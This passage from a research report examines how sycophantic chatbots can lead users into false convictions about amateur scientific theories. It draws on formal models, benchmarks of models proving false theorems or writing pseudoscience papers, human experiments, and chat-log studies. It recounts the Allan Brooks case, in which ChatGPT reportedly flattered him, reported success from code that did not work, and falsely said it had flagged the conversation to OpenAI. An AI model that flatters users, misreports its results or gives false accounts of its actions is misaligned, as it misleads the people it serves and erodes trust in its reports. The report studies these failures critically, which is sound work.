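Treating three chats with one model as independent also overstates the evidence, because the chats share the same training and perhaps the same memory. If an honest critic repeated one judgment three times, its praise would count only once, and the probability that the theory is good would be about 7.5%. Criticism from the flatterer is much more informative than its praise. The flatterer criticizes 5% of good theories and 10% of bad ones, so a single criticism halves the odds that a theory is good.

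### How a careful reasoner can spiral

In a real conversation, the user's growing confidence also affects what the user says next, and so what the chatbot has to agree with. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a formal model of this loop. Their simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim and updates perfectly by Bayes's rule. A conversation lasts 100 rounds, each with four steps:

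1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current confidence. A user who is 70% sure of the claim asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. With probability π, the bot gives whichever report best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
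4. The user updates on the report, believing that the bot is always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as a conversation in which the user ever becomes 99% confident in the false answer. Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user reaches that point when reports favouring the false answer outnumber those favouring the true one by twelve. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and became more common as π rose, with a significant increase even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled, because the replies contained no information about the world. A bot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero, and the difference shows how much the feedback loop contributes.

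Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which truths to report. In 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way, so the bot can report a misleading one. An impartial bot reports such a piece only 40% of the time. A chatbot discussing a broad theory has far more than two true facts to choose from.

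Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may flatter and uses its replies to estimate how often it does. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π, the probability that the bot flatters, was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, spirals declined because constant flattery is easy to detect. When the bot could only say true things, informed users still spiraled more often than the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that could make things up, probably because selective truth is harder to notice.

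The effect on informed users must be small, because probability theory limits how often someone with a correct model of the bot can go badly wrong. For a user who starts at 50% confidence in the falsehood, the chance of ever reaching 99% is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the flattery rates the user initially considered possible. The paper's title is accurate, but the large effects occur among users who trust the bot completely. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

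Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related result by a different method and also tested it on people. In their model, the chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis. On average, these examples match what the user's existing beliefs predict, so a reply leaves the average belief unchanged. But each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis they proposed. If 1% of users began with the right theory, about 1% would end with it, and nearly everyone would be more confident.

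In both models, flattery strengthens a belief that someone already partly holds, but neither model explains where that initial belief comes from. In Chandra's model, a user who gave a theory a 1% chance would assert it in only 1% of the early rounds, and the flattering chatbot would mostly endorse the user's doubts.

### Flattery or cheap writing

The rival explanation is that people had grand theories before chatbots, but few wrote them up as papers. If 1,000 people hold such theories and chatbots raise the share who write them up from 2% to 20%, submissions rise tenfold with no new believers. Mills raises a version of this explanation by comparing today's "AI whisperers" with the "Snapewives", who believed they channelled the fictional wizard Severus Snape.

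The two causes call for different remedies. If flattery creates the conviction, honest criticism before submission could stop many of these papers. If chatbots mainly save labour, people will submit anyway, and venues will have to ration their reviewers' attention. Both causes could affect the same person, since praise may persuade someone to submit an old theory that the chatbot has made easy to write up.

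Dated records would help to separate the two explanations. Old notes, emails or forum posts that contain the theory would be evidence that AI made it easier to write up, while a chat log that begins with a casual question and ends with a claimed discovery would be evidence of flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses chat logs from 19 users, but all of them reported psychological harm, so they can't represent authors in general. A fair test would need logs from a random sample of rejected authors, with measures of their confidence at the start and at the end.

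Changes in the models could also show whether flattery or easier writing drives submissions. If flattery does, submissions should fall when a company makes its chatbot more critical without making it a worse writer. If easier writing does, they should rise as chatbots get better at drafting and research, however flattering they are. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was in use too briefly for this comparison, and no later change has clearly separated flattery from writing ability. *DelusionEval* (Moore et al., 2026) found that current chatbots still show behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

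The theories' subject matter gives some evidence about whether praise or easier writing explains their increase. Easier writing alone would bring more of the kinds of theories people had before, in better prose. It can't explain posts about a chatbot that woke up during a conversation, because that belief requires the conversation. Easier writing better explains the later, more ordinary-looking experiments, though praise could have kept those authors going as well. Contaldi found that arXiv's recent surge was largest in mathematics and statistics. This also suggests easier production, since flattery should matter least where others can check the work, though many of those authors are professionals.

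An experiment could separate the effect of flattery from the effect of drafting help. Researchers would recruit people with half-formed theories and randomly assign each a chatbot that is either flattering or candid, and that either drafts the paper or only discusses the theory. They would record each person's confidence before and after, and whether the person submits a paper. If flattery is the main cause, people with the flattering chatbot will submit more often, even when they have to write the paper themselves. If the main cause is that chatbots make papers easier to write, people with drafting help will submit more often, even after candid criticism.

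## What experiments show about flattery and belief

Researchers have separately tested parts of the process by which a flattering chatbot could lead someone to a false belief. Some experiments give models false or pseudoscientific claims and count how often the models agree. Others have people talk to an agreeable chatbot and measure how their confidence changes. The experiments on models are closer to the case of amateur theories because several use mathematics or physics, while most of the experiments on people concern personal conflicts or politics.

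### False theorems

In mathematics, researchers can confirm that a claim is false before they show it to a model. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 high-school competitions. An LLM rewrote them as plausible but false theorems, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reworded or discarded the weak ones, which left 504. In one original problem, the solver is given the six corners of a hexagon and has to find the difference between its largest and smallest possible areas. In the false version, the model is told to show that the difference is 40.

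All ten models in the test "proved" false theorems. GPT-5 did so in 29.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.2%. Most models did worse on harder problems. On tasks that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false theorems when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. An amateur with a new theory is asking about a problem nobody has solved, so the 47.7% rate is probably the better guide.

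Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, but flattery may explain only part of it. In one variation, they edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion, and the rate of false proofs rose by up to 16 points. Deference to the user's opinion can't explain that increase. The models seem to accept whatever premise a request contains, whoever supplied it. Developers who removed the flattery would therefore not necessarily stop models from giving users confident proofs of false claims.

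Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement first lowered its rate by 34 points, to about 36%. The improvement came mainly from answers in which the model corrected the theorem without noting the change, then proved the corrected version. A specialist would probably notice the substitution, but an amateur could easily believe that the model had proved the original claim.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research group, applied the test at research level. The researchers built a collection called BrokenArXiv by taking 87 statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and altering each to contradict its source. A model passes if it labels the statement false or reports that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

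Mathematical ability doesn't account for these gaps. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on research questions with a definite answer (67.0% and 66.4%), but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as likely to reject a false statement. The researchers warn that unsupported claims of proof are dangerous when non-experts use models for research. Such figures go out of date quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than its predecessor, and companies have released newer models since the test in May 2026.

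### Pseudoscience on request

Many amateur theories are less precise than a false theorem, and *PseudoBench* (2026) tested claims more like them. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities collected claims from Wikipedia's entries on pseudoscience and from a Chinese forum for amateur science. They kept 200 that were "not even wrong", meaning they were untestable or broke well-established scientific principles. They then gave each claim, with its supposed evidence, to seven AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had to design a study, run it and write a paper supporting the claim.

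The agents almost always wrote the requested paper, taking an average of 3.5 to 14 minutes. No agent refused outright more than 4% of the time. The agents rejected the claim in at most 13.4% of the papers they wrote.

The main result, a best "resistance" score of 27.4%, is easy to misread. The researchers average three marks, for the paper's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness, and subtract that average from 100. A very well presented paper that refuted the claim would therefore score only about 67%. The refusal rates better measure whether an agent went along with the claim.

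Those rates depend heavily on the instructions. When the researchers replaced the request for a supporting paper with a neutral one, the share of papers by OpenAI's Codex agent that rejected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. The researchers count the other 51.5% as support for pseudoscience. That is probably too harsh, because a paper counted as a rejection only if it got the lowest of five marks for preserving the claim, so papers that only weakened the claim were counted as support. An amateur who asks for help writing up a theory is making a request closer to the original than to the neutral one.

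Agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully (86 to 87 points out of 100) than claims about mathematics or about consciousness and mystic energy (74 to 75). The researchers suggest that mathematical claims scored lower because an agent can check them by calculation, and mystical claims because they fall outside normal scientific discussion. Physics claims offer formulas and models to build on and are often hard to refute quickly. Alignment was not one of the categories, but by this reasoning an agent should give more help to a framework with equations and a few experiments than to a story about an awakened chatbot.

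Another test included an amateur among its simulated users. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, had the AI assistant Claude Code design and run most of the test. They tested 13 models on requests ranging from innocent curiosity to deliberate fraud, according to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*. At the innocent end, a user with spare-time ideas about gravity asked where "regular people" could post their theories. Alemi thinks a model should steer such a person away from arXiv.

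When the simulated users asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. When they followed up with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some requests. These results combine requests from curious users with requests from users attempting fraud, so they don't show how often the gravity theorist got help. Claude models resisted fraudulent requests best, but Claude designed most of the test, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

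### Long conversations

A few bland follow-ups were enough to change the outcome, and the conversations behind amateur theories often run to hundreds of turns. Paech's *Spiral-Bench* automates a shorter version of such a conversation. Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, suggestible "seeker" who may brainstorm wild ideas, chase a conspiracy theory or behave manically. The seeker talks for 20 turns with the model under test, which isn't told that the user is simulated. GPT-5 then scores each turn for risky behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as pushing back. The full test has 30 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

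The ranking depends on the simulated users. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with different simulated users. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi objects that the scoring counts every claim of AI consciousness as risky or delusional. A model could therefore lose points for sensibly discussing whether LLMs in general are conscious, although the reports of harm Zvi recalls concern claims about a particular chatbot.

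*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used the same simulated user but had two people grade every conversation. The researchers wrote 14 openings and tried each on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat website and the API (which lets software call a model directly), for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less likely to escalate or reinforce a delusion.

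Results from the website and the API differed widely, and the same models also behaved differently when tested through the API two months apart. Nearly all automated tests use the API, while most amateurs presumably use an app or a website, so a model's score on Spiral-Bench is only a rough guide to how it behaves with them. Only one of the 14 openings involved developing a theory, so only four conversations covered the subject most relevant to this report.

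### What agreement does to people

A model that endorses false claims does more harm if people take its praise seriously. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that they do, at least when the subject is a personal conflict. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the actions involved deception or were illegal. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship.

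Participants also rated the sycophantic model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. PsyPost reported that they often described it as fair and honest. In one of the designs, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the comparison group heard from a model instructed to be critical but polite, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the criticism. The experiments also measured attitudes to a dispute, in which there is often no correct answer, so they can't show how well people judge a scientific idea after hearing it praised.

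Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied politically divisive topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, which suggests that amateurs may dismiss a chatbot's criticism of their theories as bias.

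Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided choice of facts made users more certain. A developer could therefore remove every compliment and still leave users overconfident. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues of a truthful but selective chatbot suggest the same.

Batista and Griffiths ran the experiment most like research, because participants had to discover something. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another set of three numbers. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example tends to make people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". The five groups of participants differed only in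 the instructions given to GPT-5.1.

| What the assistant had to do | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sets that fit the rule but contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instruction about the numbers | 11.8% |
| Show sets that fit both the rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

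The ordinary assistant, which had no further instructions, acted much like the one told to confirm each guess. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points among people using the ordinary assistant and by 9.5 among those whose guesses were confirmed. It fell by 20.6 points among people who saw contradicting examples and by 56.8 among those who saw random ones. People who received lavish praise did no worse at finding the rule than those with the ordinary assistant, which again suggests that the choice of evidence does more harm than the praise.

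The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 5.9% is about six people, and the comparison between the ordinary assistant and random numbers was exploratory. About 16% of the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed. The task took a typical participant five and a half minutes, and nobody had months of work to defend. The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to amateur theorists, because a chatbot that helps develop a theory also selects which examples and analogies its user sees.

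### Asking a fresh model

The usual advice to someone with a chatbot-assisted theory is to ask a different model. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* gives the most careful version. The theorist opens a new account, or turns off memory and personalisation, and decides in advance how much weight to give the answer. The theorist then attaches the theory to a prompt that doesn't say who wrote it. The prompt asks whether the theory is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this is real research or the work of someone fooled by an LLM. Theorists should also resist showing the criticism to the chatbot that helped them, because it may well persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

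Experiments support each of these precautions separately. Sharma and colleagues found that models comment more warmly on text the user claims to have written, which is a reason to hide the author's identity. *Syco-bench*, a set of four tests, compares a model's opinion of an idea when the user claims it with its opinion when the idea belongs to someone else, and finds substantial differences between models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the phrasings "I believe" and "They believe" produced different amounts of sycophancy. Jain and colleagues' findings about memory profiles support switching off memory.

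Asking for an assessment in a single message also seems wise. Kim and Khashabi (2025), as summarised in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), found that models gave way more often when a user's objection came as conversational feedback than when it was part of an evaluation task. An author who argues with the review soon loses the advantage of asking in a single message. *Sweet Talkers* also reports that the question "Are you sure?" can make models change their answers 46% of the time and lower their overall performance by 17%. The question adds no new information, so an author has no reason to feel reassured if a model withdraws its criticism in response. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies two flaws in a standard test of this behaviour, but the models it tested still gave way to rebuttals of every strength.

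These precautions should make a review less flattering, but not necessarily more accurate. Batista and Griffiths's experiment gives some support to Mills's warning about critics that attack everything. An assistant that always contradicted participants' guesses lowered their confidence, but it did not lead significantly more of them to the rule (14.1%, compared with 8.4% when the assistant always confirmed their guesses). Random examples, chosen without regard to the guess, led to about twice as many discoveries as contradiction did. By analogy, an author learns most from evidence that doesn't depend on what the author or a critic wants to show.

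The tests on false claims can't show whether a fresh model can tell good claims from bad ones. BrokenArXiv and PseudoBench contain only bad claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score on BrokenArXiv. Petrov and colleagues also gave their models the original, true problems, but a model could fail those either by wrongly rejecting the problem or by writing a poor proof.

These figures suggest that a model's favourable review is weak evidence that a theory is right. Suppose that 1% of new theories are right and, generously, that a model endorses all of them. If it also endorses 28.3% of wrong theories, the rate at which GPT-5.5 failed on BrokenArXiv, its endorsement multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 1/0.283, or about 3.5. That raises the probability from 1% to about 3.4%. With Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate of 95.5%, the probability would stay close to 1%.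 These calculations are only illustrative, because reviewing a theory is a different task from proving a theorem.

These tests don't measure how often the model rejects sound theories, so they don't show how informative an unfavourable review is. A rejection would be decisive if the model never rejected a sound theory, but uninformative if it rejected sound theories as often as bad ones, at 71.7%.

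### Whether AI reviews track quality

The clearest comparison with expert judgement again comes from mathematics. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, three models marked solutions to the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and people then reviewed all the marks. The table shows the average score each marker gave to three models' solutions.

| Solutions by | After human review | Marked by GPT-5.4 | Marked by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Marked by Claude Opus 4.6 |
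|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

GPT-5.4's marks for olympiad proofs agreed almost exactly with the scores after human review. The other two markers ranked the solvers correctly but were too generous to the weaker work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the weakest set 19 points too many. The agreement may look better than it is, because the reviewers were checking marks that the models had already given. Still, the best models' marks for these proofs now correlate with quality, whereas Mills wrote in 2025 that a chatbot's enthusiasm was "totally uncorrelated" with the quality of the user's ideas. An author whose theory contains a proof can get useful criticism of the proof from a good model.

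The overall idea is harder to judge. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) tests how an AI judge's scores and rankings change when complete scientific ideas are rewritten in different styles with the same content. The researchers found that presentation sways the judges. They argue that earlier work on AI judges missed this bias because it treated an idea's wording as fixed. Chatbot-assisted theories are usually written in fluent academic prose, where the bias would do the most harm. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose was no longer a sign of quality in LLM-assisted papers, but an AI reviewer that rewards style would still give it credit.

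Letting a model choose among its own answers has a similar weakness. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four responses to each false theorem and pick the best in a knockout tournament. This cut the rate of false proofs by only 8.6 points, although a judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have cut it much further. The models often preferred a convincing false proof to an answer that pointed out the error. An author who asks for several reviews and lets a chatbot pick the most persuasive one runs the same risk.

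A direct test in the alignment field would need a sample of newcomers' theories that includes both sound and unsound ones. Specialists would rate the theories without knowing who wrote them, and fresh models would review each one in its original wording and in a plain rewrite. The share of sound theories that the models rejected would show whether a harsh review is evidence against a theory.

### From confidence to a submitted theory

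In the experiments by Cheng, Rathje, Batista and their respective colleagues, participants judged a quarrel, a political question or a number puzzle, and the researchers measured their attitudes and confidence soon afterwards. The experiments give good evidence that agreeable chatbots can make people surer of what they already think, and some evidence that a biased choice of examples hinders discovery. None of them followed an amateur from a first idea to a submission, and they don't show whether the extra confidence lasts for weeks, survives a friend's criticism or leads someone to write a paper.

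People who spend months on a theory also differ from paid volunteers, who did not choose their topic and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Months of work could make amateurs more open to flattery than the volunteers were. It could also mean that they were already certain before they opened the chatbot, in which case flattery would have added little to their confidence.

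## What case reports and chat logs show

Unlike the experiments, chat logs can cover the weeks or months in which someone came to believe they had made a discovery, and they record the order of events message by message. But nearly all the logs that reporters and researchers have studied come from people who say the episode harmed them.

### How Allan Brooks came to believe in a new mathematics

The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto who gave the New York Times his entire ChatGPT history. The newspaper published its account in August 2025, and DT Next also ran it as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The account begins on 6 May 2025 with a children's video about pi that Brooks's eight-year-old son had asked him to watch. Brooks then asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms.

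The conversation turned to number theory and physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT switched from fairly accurate explanation to flattery. ChatGPT later called a vague idea about mathematics and time "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

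The idea became "chronoarithmics", in which numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. According to Futurism, Brooks asked ChatGPT to help choose a name because "temporal math" was too close to an existing field, and they settled on the new word partly for its "strong, clear identity". So the invented terms that eggsyntax lists as a warning sign may come from the chatbot as much as from the author.

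Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. When these made little progress, it reported success anyway. The reporters showed the work to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who found neither the formulas nor the programs persuasive. Tao said the text confused the precise technical meanings of terms with their informal ones. He added that an LLM asked for code to verify something will often "take the path of least resistance and just cheat". Working code is some evidence for a theory when the author can read it, but Brooks lacked the training to notice that the reported test results were false.

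The encryption results, if real, would have put the world's payment systems in danger, and ChatGPT told Brooks to warn people. He wrote to security professionals and government agencies. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others' silence was a sign of how serious the findings were. Over 21 days, he spent 300 hours in the conversation, writing about 90,000 words and receiving more than a million.

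Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, later obtained the full transcript from Brooks. It is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Adler found that ChatGPT had several times told Brooks, wrongly, that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, so Brooks had reason to think that someone at the company might be looking into it (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Fortune's Chinese edition). Although Adler knew how the story ended, he began to doubt his own expertise after reading the transcript, according to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

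### Fifty reassurances and a second opinion

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that his discovery was real. Because these answers all came from the same chatbot, together they are little more evidence than a single answer.

They are also hard to explain as simple agreement, because a chatbot that agreed with whatever its user had just said, as in the formal model of spiralling, would have agreed with his doubts too. Perhaps models treat a question such as "do I sound crazy?" as a sign that the user hopes to hear "no". Another explanation, from Toner, is that chatbots are "improv machines", which use the conversation so far to work out what should come next. Advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend doesn't fit a story about a groundbreaking discovery.

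In late May, when the experts still hadn't replied, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the project could be a hallucination. It answered, "The work is sound." He then described the project to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chances that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took this assessment back to ChatGPT, which agreed after a long exchange that none of the work was real. eggsyntax advises against going back to the original chatbot like this, but Brooks had already begun to doubt.

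Starting a new conversation may have helped Brooks more than switching to Gemini did. The reporters took excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from his ChatGPT transcript and had Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. For an author who wants a second opinion, starting a new conversation probably matters more than switching to another company's model. But the test was small, and the reporters don't describe giving a new ChatGPT conversation the summary that Brooks gave to Gemini.

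Brooks's friends were not a reliable check either. He sent screenshots to a friend of 20 years, who replied that Brooks might be onto something. That friend and others came to believe in the discovery, but none of them could assess the mathematics any better than Brooks could.

The log begins with a casual question and ends with a claimed discovery, as one would expect if flattery creates conviction. It starts about a week after OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update to GPT-4o, so that version can't be the explanation. Nothing in the account suggests that Brooks had a theory before that afternoon, and it is hard to see how he would have reached this one alone. No transcript can show whether something else would have drawn him in. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat and the therapist who later treated Brooks disagreed about his state of mind, which is a good reason not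 to diagnose anyone from a log.

Brooks now campaigns for stronger safety measures and is suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*). This gives him a stake in how people understand the case, but the transcript dates from the events themselves, so it doesn't depend on his memory.

### Nineteen logs, message by message

One transcript can't show which of its features are typical. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines logs from 19 people. Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who had read the Brooks conversation for the New York Times, led the study. Some participants volunteered through a survey about how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The study can therefore show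 what happens in delusional conversations, but not how common they are.

The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read in full. After reading samples, the team defined 28 codes, with examples, for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. An LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7, or 9 for some codes, counted as a match. To check the results, three people judged 20 messages for each code without seeing the LLM's scores.

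| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages | Matches in the check | Matches that most human judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or endorsed the user's ideas, efforts or feelings | 65% | 18 | 15 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 13 | 4 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 9 | 3 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 12 | 9 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 14 | 13 |

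The figure for praise is fairly reliable, but the figure for grand significance, meaning claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, is not. The human judges accepted only 4 of the LLM's 13 matches. If that rate applied to all the logs, the true share would be about 12%, which is still about one chatbot message in eight. Thirteen messages are too few for a proper estimate, and the judges also had trouble with the category, as no message showed grand significance in the view of all three.

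The study's headline figure is even less precise. The text reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but a chart caption gives more than 70%. Both figures include restatements of what the user said, which good teachers also make. More seriously, the researchers had no ordinary logs for comparison. If chatbots also praise users in 65% of messages when helping with a tax return, the praise can't explain why these 19 conversations went wrong.

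Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. In one log, the chatbot supplied a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory" after the user asked for mind-blowing insights, and the two developed it together. Conversations tended to run longer after a claim of grand significance. Such claims may have kept people talking, or excited users may have both prompted the claims and stayed longer.

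### Who leads whom

Television and radio have supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them, and a chatbot might do no more than that. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this idea on almost the same logs. They used an LLM to label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, each endorsement adds to a running total z, which fades exponentially from turn to turn:

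log-odds that a message endorses a delusion = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

z₁ is a running total of the speaker's own earlier endorsements, z₂ is the same total for the other party, and each β measures how strongly its total counts. The half-life is the number of turns it takes an endorsement to lose half its influence.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average addition to log-odds |
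|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's endorsement of a delusion strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect almost vanishes within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages have the largest average effect, roughly tripling the odds that it will endorse a delusion again. The statistical model fitted the logs much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user.

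This supports Toner's description of chatbots as improvisers, and it would explain why Claude and Gemini continued from where ChatGPT left off. It also fits the *BrokenMath* result for theorems presented as the model's own suggestion. Even a chatbot that never flattered would need to be able to abandon a claim it had already endorsed.

Mehta and colleagues note that prediction over time is necessary for causation but doesn't prove it. When a conversation turned to the user's theory, both the user and the chatbot would produce more messages labelled delusional, whoever was influencing whom. The LLM that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a user's wild claim could also make the chatbot's next reply look more delusional than it was. An experiment could settle whether one causes the other, but it would mean trying to induce delusions in people, which no ethics board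 should allow.

### How many people, and which ones

The Human Line Project had received 350 cases by March 2026, its founder told Futurism. Dividing that by the number of chatbot users, which for ChatGPT alone was 700 million a week in August 2025, would not show how common such experiences are, because most people who have had one have presumably never heard of the project. The companies that run the chatbots could make a better estimate. But according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler warns that these companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. A forum essay, *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, attributes the opposite bias to the people who spread such stories, from campaigners for a pause in AI development to therapists worried about competition, though it accepts that sycophancy is a real problem.

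The evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. Mehta's team and Moore's used nearly the same logs, some from people the press had already covered, and Moore's team thanks Brooks for helping to find participants. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed many of the same people for *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*. Interviewees described seeing themselves as saviours and rejecting their families' concerns, and one said, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." The interviews add the users' own view of events, but they can't independently confirm the logs.

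Few of the people in these case reports and chat logs resemble the typical author in a moderator's queue, who may only be overrating a paper. An amateur whose AI-assisted work proved right would have no reason to send the chat log to a support group.

### Authors who tell their own stories

One first-person account, Tan's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, describes how he set out in 2024 to solve alignment with a moral framework that humans and machines could share. He was a technology founder who had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, and he had followed AI safety since his undergraduate years. ChatGPT validated every connection he made, from evolutionary biology to game theory. He told friends about the project but not in detail, because he wanted to perfect the ideas first. After about three months he was in hospital, and he has since recovered.

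Tan believes that ChatGPT played a central role because it had been reshaping his beliefs for months, but he also lists exams, several nights without sleep and an earlier, milder breakdown as causes. His reading is reasonable, though he can't know how the winter would have gone without ChatGPT. His interest in alignment came before the chatbot, which fits the idea that flattery strengthens a belief someone already partly holds. He was also keeping his theory back until it was ready, which shows why moderators may never see the most serious cases.

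Some people come to believe ideas they first took up as a working premise or as fiction. The Reddit user whose psychosis Mills describes in *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* started from the premise that the chatbot was conscious and realised only afterwards that the questions had been leading. One of Moore's participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character. People who develop speculative theories also reason from premises they don't yet believe, and a long conversation may make it easy to forget which ones they were.

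Reading about a similar case can lead someone to give up a false belief. Michigan Public (2026) reports that another man was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the New York Times article about Brooks, and that he recognised his own story a few paragraphs in.

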